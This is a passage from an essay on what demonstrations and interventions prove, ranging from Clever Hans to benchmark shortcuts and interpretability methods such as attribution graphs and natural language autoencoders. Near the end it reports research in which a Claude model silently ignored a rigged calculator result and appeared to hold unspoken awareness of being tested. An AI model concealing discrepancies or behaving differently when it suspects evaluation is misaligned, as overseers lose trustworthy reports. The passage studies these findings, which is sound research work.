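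Šekrst and Geld see a similar danger in natural language autoencoders, the paired models whose description of Claude's internal state mentioned a rabbit. During training, the first model earns a reward if the second can rebuild the original activation from the description. A description can therefore succeed without being true, as long as it identifies the activation, just as a librarian could find a book that was always catalogued under the same wrong title. The rebuilt activations capture roughly 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals, but this figure measures how closely the activations match, not whether the descriptions are accurate. Anthropic nevertheless announced the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and some news outlets then reported that it revealed what models actually think.

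Unlike Kempelen, who knew that his explanation was false, Anthropic is not deceiving its audience. It acknowledges that the descriptions can be wrong and checks findings with other methods. In one experiment, its researchers also intervened in the model. They edited a description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, converted the edit into a change in the activation, and saw the model's answers change. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the internal state to the answers, but point out that the state need not be a belief, since a simple representation of the task's instructions would produce the same result.

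### What else demonstrations are for

Demonstrators usually want more than agreement. In *The Demonstration Society*, Rosental (2021) examines how people prepare and perform demonstrations. His examples range from influencers' makeup videos to North Korean displays of military might, according to the American Sociological Association Culture Section's *New Book Summary* (2021). He regards demonstrations as a way to prove, persuade and promote, and as a form of exchange. Alliances and careers can depend on them. Rosental compares modern technology demos with the public experiments of Boyle's time and with nineteenth-century magic-lantern shows.

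In the 1980s, people at the MIT Media Lab often said "Demo or die!" Eckel and Ernst (2023), in *TechDemo*, explain it as a warning that people who don't show an audience what their technology can do may disappear. An AI company that invites journalists to see a steered chatbot may also hope to attract researchers or reassure customers. These motives give the company a strong reason to rehearse and to leave out whatever doesn't work, though they don't make the result false. Rosental does not think such events are all-powerful, and he titled one of his chapters "Performances with Limited Power".

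### What control is worth

Defenders of demonstrations can reply that control is evidence of understanding. If, as Greenpeace alleged, the Board chose a soft-nosed locomotive and a harmless angle of impact, and took the wheels off the wagon to protect the flask, its engineers must have known a good deal about how flasks break.

How much understanding a demonstration requires depends on how the demonstrator gained control of the model. Suppose that pushing a model in a random direction produces something striking once in a hundred attempts. A researcher who tries 300 directions has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one worth showing. That direction may work at every performance, even if the researcher has no idea why. But suppose a visitor names a new concept and the researcher produces it at the first attempt. On the same assumption, luck would produce this only one time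 in a hundred, and three such successes in a row only one time in a million. The sceptical case is therefore much weaker when someone other than the maker chooses what to show.

Fraud is a poor reason for general scepticism. Greenpeace agreed that the flask was intact, and the case against Marshall's conclusion is just as good if everyone involved was honest. Fraud does happen, though, and small deceptions are common in entertainment. Collins once watched a lecture on explosives in which a blast split a wooden stool in two, then found that the stool had been broken beforehand and lightly patched. Makers can also lose control of a demonstration in public, as the plane crash showed. An audience should give more credit to a live demonstration that might have failed than to a film that its makers could have reshot.

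If there is no fraud, none of this criticism undermines the claim that the effect occurred. Hobbes offered other explanations for what the pump did, which would have been unnecessary if nothing had happened. But the demonstration is evidence of reliability only under conditions close to those the maker has rehearsed. In December 1984 a train of petrol tankers caught fire in a British tunnel and burned much hotter than the official tests for fuel flasks required. The crash in July had not shown how a flask would cope with such a fire.

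A demonstration can support the causal claim only if it includes a control condition, such as the push in a random direction. Testing the claims about description and prevalence takes many replies that the presenter has not picked, so the demonstration cannot support them. The claim about meaning would need further evidence besides those replies.

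## The case for controlled testing in the Clever Hans investigation

In the summer of 1904, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher, showed his horse, Clever Hans, to visitors daily in a courtyard in the north of Berlin. He charged nothing and let visitors move around freely and stand close to the horse. Hans tapped out numbers with a forefoot and nodded or shook his head for yes and no. When someone asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times, then ten. He could apparently also read German, tell the time and pick out the note that spoiled a chord.

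Hans's performances were harder to dismiss than the demonstrations that Hobbes and Greenpeace complained about. Visitors could ask their own questions, and Hans sometimes answered them when von Osten was away. Thousands of people, including professional trainers, watched over several months, and none could find a regular signal. There was probably no fraud. Yet Hans couldn't count, let alone add fractions. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) explains how he found this out as a young psychologist at the University of Berlin.

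Von Osten had spent four years teaching Hans much as he would a child. To explain the word "and", he hid part of a row of wooden pins behind a cloth, let Hans tap the number still in view, then had someone lift the cloth so that Hans could tap the rest. He rewarded right answers with bread or carrots. He believed that the shape of a skull reveals intelligence, and had chosen Hans partly for his head, according to the University of Wuppertal's *The thinking horse from Elberfeld*, a 2021 interview with the ethicist Heike Baranzke.

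Many people were sure there was a trick, but they disagreed about what it was. One blamed von Osten's slouch hat, another his long coat, and another the hand he put into his pocket for carrots. Others proposed body heat or rays from the brain. Pfungst remarks that each person thought his own explanation was the only correct one but could convince nobody else.

### The September commission

In July a sceptical zoologist and explorer named Schillings came to see the horse. Within about a week he could get correct answers by himself, and he was soon bringing new guests every day. His success convinced some people that von Osten could not be signalling, while others decided that Schillings was part of the deception.

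Carl Stumpf, who directed the university's Psychological Institute, called for an investigation. Thirteen men, including a schoolteacher, the director of the Berlin zoo and a circus manager named Paul Busch, met for about four hours a day on 11 and 12 September. They set out only to decide whether anyone was helping the horse on purpose. In his introduction to Pfungst's book, Stumpf calls the group a sort of court of honour for von Osten and Schillings and says it would have been "an absurd travesty" as a scientific commission.

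The members each watched one part of von Osten's body, such as his head, eyes or right hand, except Busch, who watched his behaviour as a whole. None of them saw a signal. They also had von Osten crouch behind another questioner, out of the horse's sight, and Hans still got nearly everything right, but that questioner knew the answers.

One series of trials came close to the test that later settled the matter. Schillings gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten, who had been indoors, then came back and asked the horse to do a sum with it. In five attempts, Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. The members were impressed that Hans could repeat a number von Osten had never heard. Pfungst later suggested that someone still in the courtyard had remembered the number and given it away, though he couldn't be certain.

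The commission reported that it had found no tricks. It also excluded unintentional signals "of the kind which are at present familiar", and recommended a serious investigation. It did not conclude that Hans could do arithmetic, but Stumpf complained that many people thought it had. Some still do, and a short history in the Sun Journal reports that after a year of testing the commission found no trickery and Hans was "indeed clever". Poundstone writes in *Horse sense about AI* that the German board of education set up the commission, but Stumpf wrote that nobody had delegated it.

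The commission's failure to see a signal was good evidence against the coarse signals used in circuses, but weak evidence against anything finer. Stumpf mistakenly expected any involuntary signal to be some kind of faint whisper, because he couldn't believe that a horse would notice a movement that Busch had missed.

### Questions nobody could answer

Stumpf's smaller team, which included Pfungst and Erich von Hornbostel as record-keeper, worked from 13 October to 29 November, about four times a week. They put up a canvas tent in the courtyard to keep out the crowds. Hans responded reliably only to von Osten and Schillings, so Pfungst first befriended the horse, who soon answered him just as readily.

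Pfungst's main test compared questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers nobody present knew. He alternated the two so that no one could blame the failures on a tired or moody horse. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear, then Pfungst whispered another. Neither man heard the other's number, so only Hans could have known the sum. They then repeated each problem with the answer known.

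| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Nobody present knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% correct in 42 trials | 8% correct in 49 trials |
| Find a word in a row of placards | 100% correct in 14 trials | 0% correct in 12 trials |
| Add two whispered numbers | 94% correct in 31 trials | 10% correct in 31 trials |

In one series, von Osten held up number cards himself. When he had not looked at the card, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 and 17 for a 10. Hans tapped both numbers correctly once von Osten had looked.

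Hans therefore needed somebody who knew the answer. To find out which sense he used, Pfungst fitted him with blinders 15 centimetres square. The questioner knew the answer in every trial, but Hans could not always see him. Hans was right in only two of the 35 trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner (6%), and in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could. In the other 11 trials, the team couldn't tell whether he had looked round the edge. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* gives the 6% as his success rate when von Osten did not know the answer, which conflates two experiments. The earlier experiment showed that Hans depended on someone else's knowledge, and the blinder experiment showed that he used sight to get the answer from them.

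An earlier test with smaller blinders could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. Hans kept straining to see the questioner, and in 39 of the 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He got 72% of those right, but only 24% of the 25 trials in which he definitely saw nothing. Counting both groups as trials without sight, as von Osten did, gives about 34 correct answers out of 64, or 53%, which would make it look as if Hans could answer without seeing anyone. Pfungst kept the doubtful trials separate and got bigger blinders.

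### What a wrong answer is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much each answer in the addition trials should have changed an observer's mind. It is the probability of the answer if Hans could add, divided by its probability if he picked up a cue from someone who knew the sum.

When the questioner knew the sum, Hans was right 29 times out of 31. Both explanations predict this equally well, so for each correct answer the ratio is

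(29/31) ÷ (29/31) = 1

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds between arithmetic and cue-reading unchanged, even after a thousand more correct answers, because 1¹⁰⁰⁰ is still 1. The months of successful showings in the courtyard therefore counted against luck but did not help decide between the other two explanations.

When nobody knew the sum, the two explanations come apart. A horse that can add should still get about 29 out of 31, because the sums are no harder. A horse that reads cues has nothing to read and should do about as badly as Hans did, with 3 out of 31. A wrong answer then favours cue-reading by

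(28/31) ÷ (2/31) = 14

and a right answer favours addition by (29/31) ÷ (3/31), or about 9.7. Suppose that a visitor began by thinking addition a thousand times likelier than cue-reading. Three wrong answers in a row would multiply the odds by 14³ = 2,744 in the other direction, and the visitor should now think cue-reading nearly three times likelier.

Over 28 wrong answers and three right ones, the ratio is 14²⁸ ÷ 9.7³, or about 10²⁹ in favour of cue-reading. That figure is too large to take literally, because it treats the trials as independent and takes the rate of lucky guesses from the same 31 trials. But the ratio is still above 10¹⁵ even if a horse capable of addition would get one sum in five wrong under these odd conditions and a cue-reader would guess right one time in ten.

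Von Osten held that when Hans sensed that a questioner didn't know the answer, he lost respect for him and played pranks. If that is true, wrong answers to an ignorant questioner are about as likely from a horse that can add as from one that can't, so no number of such trials can refute von Osten. The trials with blinders answer this objection better, because the questioner knew the answer and Hans had no reason to despise him. Von Osten explained those failures with another appeal to the horse's supposed emotions. He could keep adding such explanations indefinitely, but each one made his theory predict less about what Hans would do next.

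### Finding the signal and giving it on purpose

Pfungst noticed that von Osten bent forward very slightly after asking a question, as people naturally do when they want to watch a horse's foot. Hans then began to tap. When the taps reached the number von Osten expected, his head jerked up slightly and Hans stopped. Pfungst later estimated that the jerk was at most a fifth of a millimetre. Schillings made the same movement on a larger scale, and so did Pfungst before he knew about it.

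To check that the questioner's head moved before the horse's hoof, one observer timed the questioner with a stopwatch while another timed the horse. When Schillings and Pfungst asked the questions, the head nearly always moved first. Von Osten's movements were so slight that the results of his first series were unclear, and they became clearer in later series only as the observers gained practice.

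Pfungst then made the movements deliberately. When he bent forward, Hans started tapping whether or not anyone had asked him anything. If Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until the 20th tap, Hans tapped 20. If he asked for 3 plus 4 and didn't move until the 14th tap, Hans tapped 14. All 26 of these tests came out the same way. They are the best evidence against the story about pranks, since Hans followed the questioner's head even when the question called for a different number.

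Controlled tests also explained why Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number, which visitors had taken as a sign that he wanted to get a boring job over with. Questioners leaned further forward when they expected a long count, and the further they leaned, the faster he tapped. When Pfungst asked for 20 and leaned lower after the tenth tap, Hans sped up in 31 of 34 tests.

Von Osten and Schillings might still have been unusual, or might have been giving signals knowingly. Pfungst tested this at the Psychological Institute by playing the part of the horse. Someone stood on his right and concentrated on a number while he tapped with his right hand until he thought he saw a signal. He tested 25 people, including children of five and six, without telling them what he was looking for. All but two made the same involuntary movement, usually smaller than a millimetre. The exceptions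 were scientists who thought very abstractly, one of whom had repeatedly tried and failed to get a response from Hans. With practice, Pfungst could read numbers as high as 96. He could also tell whether someone was thinking of 3 + 2 or 2 + 3, because a weaker jerk marked the end of the first number.

In other trials, Pfungst asked 12 people to think of one of four or six ideas, such as "up", "left" or "no", and then tried to identify it. He was right in 73% of 350 trials, compared with the 17% to 25% expected from guessing. He also attached levers to people's heads to trace their movements on smoked paper, enlarging the vertical movements five times. In 40 tracings from four people, the head jerk averaged one millimetre. Two of the four knew what he was studying and were so afraid of spoiling the results that their movements faded away. His success with one of them fell from 73% to 20%.

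The laboratory work explains how so many honest people made the same mistake. They all shared one source of error. A stranger who came to Berlin to check von Osten's claims and got answers from the horse was unknowingly giving Hans those answers.

### Von Osten, Krall and the Elberfeld horses

Popular versions of the story usually end with Stumpf's report of 9 December 1904, but the report did not persuade von Osten. When Hans first failed with the blinders on, von Osten was so surprised and angry with the horse that the investigators felt sure he would change his mind. The next day he believed in Hans as firmly as ever. When Stumpf told him the results, he forbade further experiments because, he said, their purpose had been to confirm his theories. Schillings, by contrast, stopped believing Hans could think after the early tests in which nobody knew the answer, and he kept volunteering for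 experiments.

Von Osten kept showing Hans. Visitors who had heard about the head movements came to look for them, and went home saying that the claim was unfounded. Stumpf never accused von Osten of cheating. He wrote that anyone who had invented such signals and taught them to other people without their knowledge would be "a fraud, but also a genius of first rank".

When von Osten died in 1909, Hans went to Karl Krall, a rich jeweller from Elberfeld who had never accepted Pfungst's explanation. Vezzani (2013) recounts in *The Elberfeld Horses* how Krall taught other horses by von Osten's methods. Two stallions, Muhamed and Zarif, were soon apparently working out roots in a few seconds. Krall's 1912 book about the horses ran to more than 500 pages. The psychologist Édouard Claparède called it the most sensational event ever in animal psychology. Pfungst asked three times to study the horses,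 and Krall refused each time.

Krall did try asking questions without knowing the answers, and admitted in his book that these tests mostly failed. Claparède tested the horses without Krall in March 1913, but they answered almost everything wrong whether or not he knew the answer. His result didn't help decide between the two explanations, because a comparison like Pfungst's needs the animal to succeed in at least one condition.

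The writer Maurice Maeterlinck seemed to do better. Alone with the horses, he drew three cards at random, set them in front of each animal without looking at them, and reported that each horse tapped the correct sum. By the calculation above, each correct answer would be strong evidence of arithmetic only if nobody in a position to signal knew the answer, and at Elberfeld somebody probably did. In 1913 a Danish conjurer who performed as Faustinus got access to the stable. He planted a mistake in a problem about a fourth root, and Albert, the groom, spotted it at once. Faustinus then found that Muhamed answered correctly only when the horse could see Albert, who sometimes stood well outside the stable and shook his head very slightly when it was time to stop. Once Faustinus had learned the signal, he could get right or wrong answers as he liked. Krall called off the investigation when he heard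 about this.

Pfungst had encountered a milder form of the same problem. Hans once got four out of 14 calendar questions right although the questioner didn't know the answers. The horse's keeper, who was standing nearby, knew those four dates.

The University of Wuppertal interview recounts how Krall used Berto, a blind Elberfeld horse, to argue against Pfungst's theory of visual signals, since a blind horse can't watch a groom's head. But Vezzani reports that Berto also failed when he couldn't perceive that Albert was there, which points to a nonvisual signal, though Faustinus never discovered what it was.

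Accounts of the case also tend to omit how skilled Hans was at reading people's movements. He responded reliably, from as far away as three and a half metres, to movements that Busch and the other members of the commission had looked for and missed. He had taught himself to do this while von Osten was trying to teach him arithmetic. The people in the courtyard were right that Hans had an extraordinary ability, but they misidentified it.

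Some people also drew too broad a conclusion from the negative result. Stumpf took it as support for the view that no animal up to and including the hoofed mammals can think in concepts, but one horse is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Pfungst was more careful, pointing out that Hans was a domesticated animal with an odd life. He thought the animals closest to us might still have traces of conceptual thought, and people still invoke his work when debating whether apes do.

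### Copyright tags and benchmark questions

Machine-learning researchers now use "Clever Hans" for a model that gets right answers from a cue its makers have overlooked. A well-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2019. They studied an image classifier that recognised horses well on a standard collection of photographs. By marking the parts of each picture that contributed most to the classifier's decision, they found that it sometimes relied on a line of text in the corner that identified the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this text.

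On a tagged picture of a horse, a program that recognises horses and a program that recognises tags will both output "horse", so the likelihood ratio is 1 again. The ordinary test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags, so high accuracy on them couldn't reveal the problem. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer labelled it "horse". They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, which the classifier then labelled "horse". Like Pfungst, they first found a likely cue by looking closely, then changed it to see whether the answer would change too.

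Text can contain such cues too. If 80 of the 100 statements containing the word "not" in a true-or-false test are false, a program that answers "false" to all 100 will get 80% of them right without understanding any. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (2024), Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for patterns like this in multiple-choice benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to measure language models. They trained simple classifiers on the words and short phrases in these benchmarks. The classifiers scored well on several of them, although they had none of the abilities the questions were supposed to test.

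Replacing a misleading demonstration with a systematic evaluation doesn't always solve the problem, because a benchmark can also give the wrong answer about what a model can do. Adding a thousand questions written in the same way would help no more than bringing another thousand visitors to von Osten's courtyard. Natural language autoencoders raise a similar problem when someone could guess the description from the prompt alone. There is less evidence that language models themselves rely on such cues. Pacchiardi and colleagues found some evidence that large models use word patterns in the questions, but a cue can be available without the model depending on it.

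In 2025 Nikhil Chandak and colleagues went further in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They removed the question, leaving only the answer options, and found that on popular benchmarks a model could often still pick the right one. They proposed giving the model the question without the options, so that it writes its own answer, and having a second model check whether that answer matches the correct one. The second model's judgments agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, and the method changed the ranking of several models. It removes cues in the options but not cues in the wording of the question. To catch those, an evaluator has to put the cue somewhere it leads to the wrong answer, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the car.

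## Does changing an internal state show what that state does?

Pfungst found out what Clever Hans was doing by moving his own head and watching the horse's hoof. Researchers can run much the same test on a neural network, and more cleanly, because they can change any number inside it and run it again on the same input. Kästner and Crook argue that complex AI systems call for the methods biologists use on organisms, including systematic manipulation of the parts. Critics accept that changing an internal state can show that it influences the output, but they doubt that this shows what the state is, because the same change in output often fits several descriptions of the state.

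### From Dallas to Sacramento

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Or its training data might have contained similar sentences, so that "Dallas" and "capital" lead straight to "Austin" without the Texas step. Both routes give the same answer, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model used.

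To look for the middle step, the researchers built a partial substitute for the model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the work of the model's neurons using 30 million features that are easier to read. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and drew the results as a diagram called an attribution graph. They grouped related features by hand and labelled the groups "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the diagram, "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to Austin.

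A diagram of the substitute model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They also ran the whole procedure on a sentence about Oakland and found a California group. When they suppressed the Texas group and switched on the California group in the Dallas sentence, the model answered "Sacramento".

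This result shows that the Texas features affect the answer, rather than just becoming active whenever a text mentions Dallas. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't fully explain the model's behaviour either, because the answer changed while "Dallas" was still in the sentence. The result also doesn't look like general damage. If the intervention had made the model pick another state capital at random, Sacramento would have come up about one time in 49. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before they measured any effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

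The shortcut may still exist. The researchers found direct links from Dallas features to Austin and conclude that the model uses both routes at once.

The swap also supports the label "Texas" less firmly than it seems to. One feature in the group is active on text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this sentence. The California group could also be a set of features that make "Sacramento" more likely without representing a state. The swap would produce the same answer in either case, so it hardly favours one description over the other. Two other results count somewhat against this alternative. The model stopped naming capitals when the researchers suppressed "say a capital", which suggests that the idea of a capital comes from outside the California group. The researchers also needed a stronger intervention in some swaps where the new features did not stand for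 an American state, as one would expect if the later steps normally work on states. A more direct test would repeat the swap in a sentence about the state's largest city. The answer should be Los Angeles if the group stands for California, but still Sacramento if the group only makes that word more likely.

Šekrst and Geld, who criticize newer methods, treat the Dallas experiment as the best standard available but have a reservation about its substitute, the transcoder. Researchers accept a transcoder because its outputs match the original's, but two mechanisms can match on every test while working differently inside. The original model did produce "Sacramento", which is some evidence for the transcoder, because one that badly misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that then failed to appear. But the features the researchers changed were still the transcoder's. If the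 transcoder combines two things that the model keeps separate, changing the combined feature may still produce the predicted effect while giving researchers a wrong account of the model's parts.

Lindsey and colleagues explain that some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it appears. Their technique holds the early layers at the altered values, so up to a certain layer, one feature's effects on another automatically match the diagram. They therefore rely most on the model's actual answer. The substitute model also copies the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, without explaining them.

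### A description written by the model itself

Even when this method works, a trained person needs an hour or two to understand one sentence. Natural language autoencoders, the paired models that found a rabbit in Claude's unfinished couplet, immediately give the researcher an English description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build each autoencoder from two modified copies of the model they want to study.

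1. The researchers run some text through the original model and save the activation at one word. For the Claude models they took it from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer, a complete copy of the model, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. In one place, where the numbers for a word would normally go, the researchers insert the saved activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets of text.
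3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads the description without seeing the original text. A learned adjustment turns its final state into a rebuilt activation.
4. The researchers score the description by the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ, or ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns to make this error smaller by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with training making the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely.

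They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The toy activations from the beginning were (2, 1, 3) for the apology and (1, 4, −0.5) for the invoice. Their mean is (1.5, 2.5, 1.25), and each lies at a squared distance of 5.5625 from it. If the reconstructor reads the two descriptions and produces (2, 2, 3) and (1, 4, 1), the squared errors are 1 and 2.25, which average 1.625. The fraction explained is then 1 − 1.625/5.5625, or about 0.71. The figure of 0.6 to 0.8 for the Claude versions comes from the same formula.

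The formula doesn't require readable English. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the score kept rising. Those runs left out the first stage of training, in which the researchers trained both copies on summaries where Claude guessed what a model reading the text would be "thinking about". They added this stage because untrained copies wrote nonsense, having never received an activation in place of a word. It alone brought the fraction explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the main training, the researchers also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its initial style.

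The researchers used the couplet edit to test whether a description has any causal connection to what the model does, and it worked about half the time. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house", and "carrots" to "cheese". When the resulting change to the activation was half the activation's length, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, but fewer than 80% of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house" at any strength.

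A more direct version of the experiment failed on Claude Opus 4.6. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the model wrote the same rhyme as before. The replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. They suggest that in Opus the plan may matter more at a different layer, be spread over several words, or be poorly preserved in the reconstruction. Any of these could be right, but the published verse about a ferocious mouse makes the evidence for a plan at the exact spot they edited look stronger than it is. They also acknowledge that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention might simply make "mouse" more likely everywhere, whether or not there is a plan.

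### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can score well without being true. Suppose a state is described as being active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words helps the reconstructor find the right activation. The part about softening bad news is what a reader wants to know, but the reconstructor may not need it. If that part were replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

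Šekrst and Geld make the same point with the Dallas sentence. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first explains how the model got to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only what the phrases have in common would give them equal scores. Šekrst and Geld admit that this is an idealisation, because a real activation contains much more than Texas and the two phrases would not rebuild it equally well. In practice, the score may favour wording that stays close to the text, which isn't the same as favouring a correct account of the model's reasoning.

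In an earlier experiment relevant to this question, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, which seems to support the method. But deleting a false claim related to the text also worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that a measure of truth should treat both kinds of falsehood alike, whereas a measure of closeness would produce exactly this order, since true claims are on average the closest. Their argument is the stronger one. However, the trends were noisy, and every deleted claim was about the input text, such as which Korean dynasty it mentioned, rather than about what the model was doing.

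*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a harsher test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters trained one natural language autoencoder normally and another starting from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. A Claude model then checked the claims in each autoencoder's descriptions against the text.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
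| Fraction of variance explained after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before the main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after the main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A system whose claims were more than 99% false rebuilt the activations almost as well as the ordinary system. Training on the score also made the ordinary system less accurate. The false descriptions still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, and a version trained on only the snippet about the last word scored 0.67. A few correct identifying details may account for nearly the whole score.

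Training did remove some kinds of useless text. When the experimenters made every summary end with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer stopped producing it in fewer than 100 training steps. The sentence took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the text is harder to remove, because the reconstructor can learn to use it.

This was a small, rather old model with a small training set, and the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 are much better. The same article reports that they are accurate for 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people and things, and 24% of details, with a fraction explained of only 0.61. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that, on five tasks where they could work out in advance what the activation should contain, descriptions of Claude models became more useful during training, though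 on one task accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%. The descriptions therefore contain information, but a system with a better score can be far less truthful, so a high score is no reason to believe a particular sentence.

### What the case studies add

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method, don't ask anyone to rely on the score. They warn that the verbalizer is a full language model and could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes that recur across neighbouring words, treating those themes as hypotheses and checking them by other means.

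Their most convincing case involved early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This idea appeared before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. In five such conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it and hardly mentioned any others. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found messages translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

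This evidence is hard to dismiss because the descriptions pointed to a fact about the training data that the researchers then confirmed without using the descriptions. Invented descriptions would seldom match the data this way. The finding confirms that something in the model represented Russian, but it doesn't establish whether this was a guess about the user or preparation to write in Russian, since the faulty data could have produced either.

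In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and referred back to it. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the question.

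The experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned a reward for even numbers into a penalty answers the worry about the word "mouse". The user had asked for an odd number, but with the reward in the system prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers steered with the edit at a single character of the prompt, odd answers became more common than under random steering. The edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, so the effect must have passed through some later step that connected penalties to the choice. The result is fragile, because the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

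Šekrst and Geld accept these results and say the results support their own position, because in each case the confirmation came from steering the model, tracing its features or searching its training data, not from the reconstruction score. That seems right, and it makes the disagreement narrower than the title of their paper suggests. Both sides use the descriptions to generate hypotheses and trust interventions to test them.

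Changing an internal state may not show what it represents when an independent check is hard to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of a model's internal states sometimes mention a safety test when the model's own writing doesn't. To check this, they rewrote test questions to sound more natural, such as by turning a chemistry exam question into a chat message from someone who had just made the compound. Mentions of testing fell or stayed level. The mentions also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, and were more common in tests than in ordinary use. The researchers conclude that the method can detect unspoken awareness. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-sounding prompts or the format of exam questions would have changed in the same way. The experiments show that some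 state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested.

### Interventions that work by the wrong route

So far both sides have trusted steering to settle their disagreement. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that steering can produce the predicted output through a part of the network that normally has no effect on that output.

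The paper illustrates the problem using a tiny network with three internal units that returns whatever number it receives. Unit A copies the input, but its weight in the output is 0. Unit B is always 0, though its weight is 2. Unit C copies the input and has a weight of 1, so it alone determines the output. For an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.

Suppose a researcher wants the network to behave as if the input were 5, for which the units would be (5, 0, 5). She doesn't know about C and tries the direction that mixes A and B equally, (0.71, 0.71, 0). Along this direction, the current state measures 0.71 and the target state 3.54. She multiplies the direction by the difference, 2.83, and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), to the units. The units are now (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as she predicted, even though C is still 1. The difference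 she measured came entirely from A, which can't affect the output. The output changed because she also raised B, which never varies in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given an unfinished sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to", the model adds "Mary". They tried to make it prefer "John" by using activations from sentences with the two names in the opposite order. A search program found the most effective direction in each of two places. One was a block of neurons in layer 8 that earlier research had found to contribute little. The other was the residual stream just after that layer, which is the running total to which every layer adds its results. The table gives the share of the preference for "Mary" that each intervention removed. At 100%, no preference is left on average, and above 100%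 the model leans towards "John".

| What the researchers replaced | Neuron block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that later steps can't use | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

Together, the three rows suggest that the residual stream holds information about the order of the names but the neuron block does not. The top row alone would suggest that both do. In the neuron block, removing the part that could never have influenced the output by itself eliminates most of the effect, and replacing everything makes the model slightly more confident of "Mary". A block that carried the information should not behave like that. The researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's learned weights with random numbers.

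They acknowledge that the block might instead hold two signals about the names that normally cancel out, but they consider this unlikely. In a larger model, they used the same kind of direction to change the facts the model gave, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. This may explain why other researchers had managed to edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

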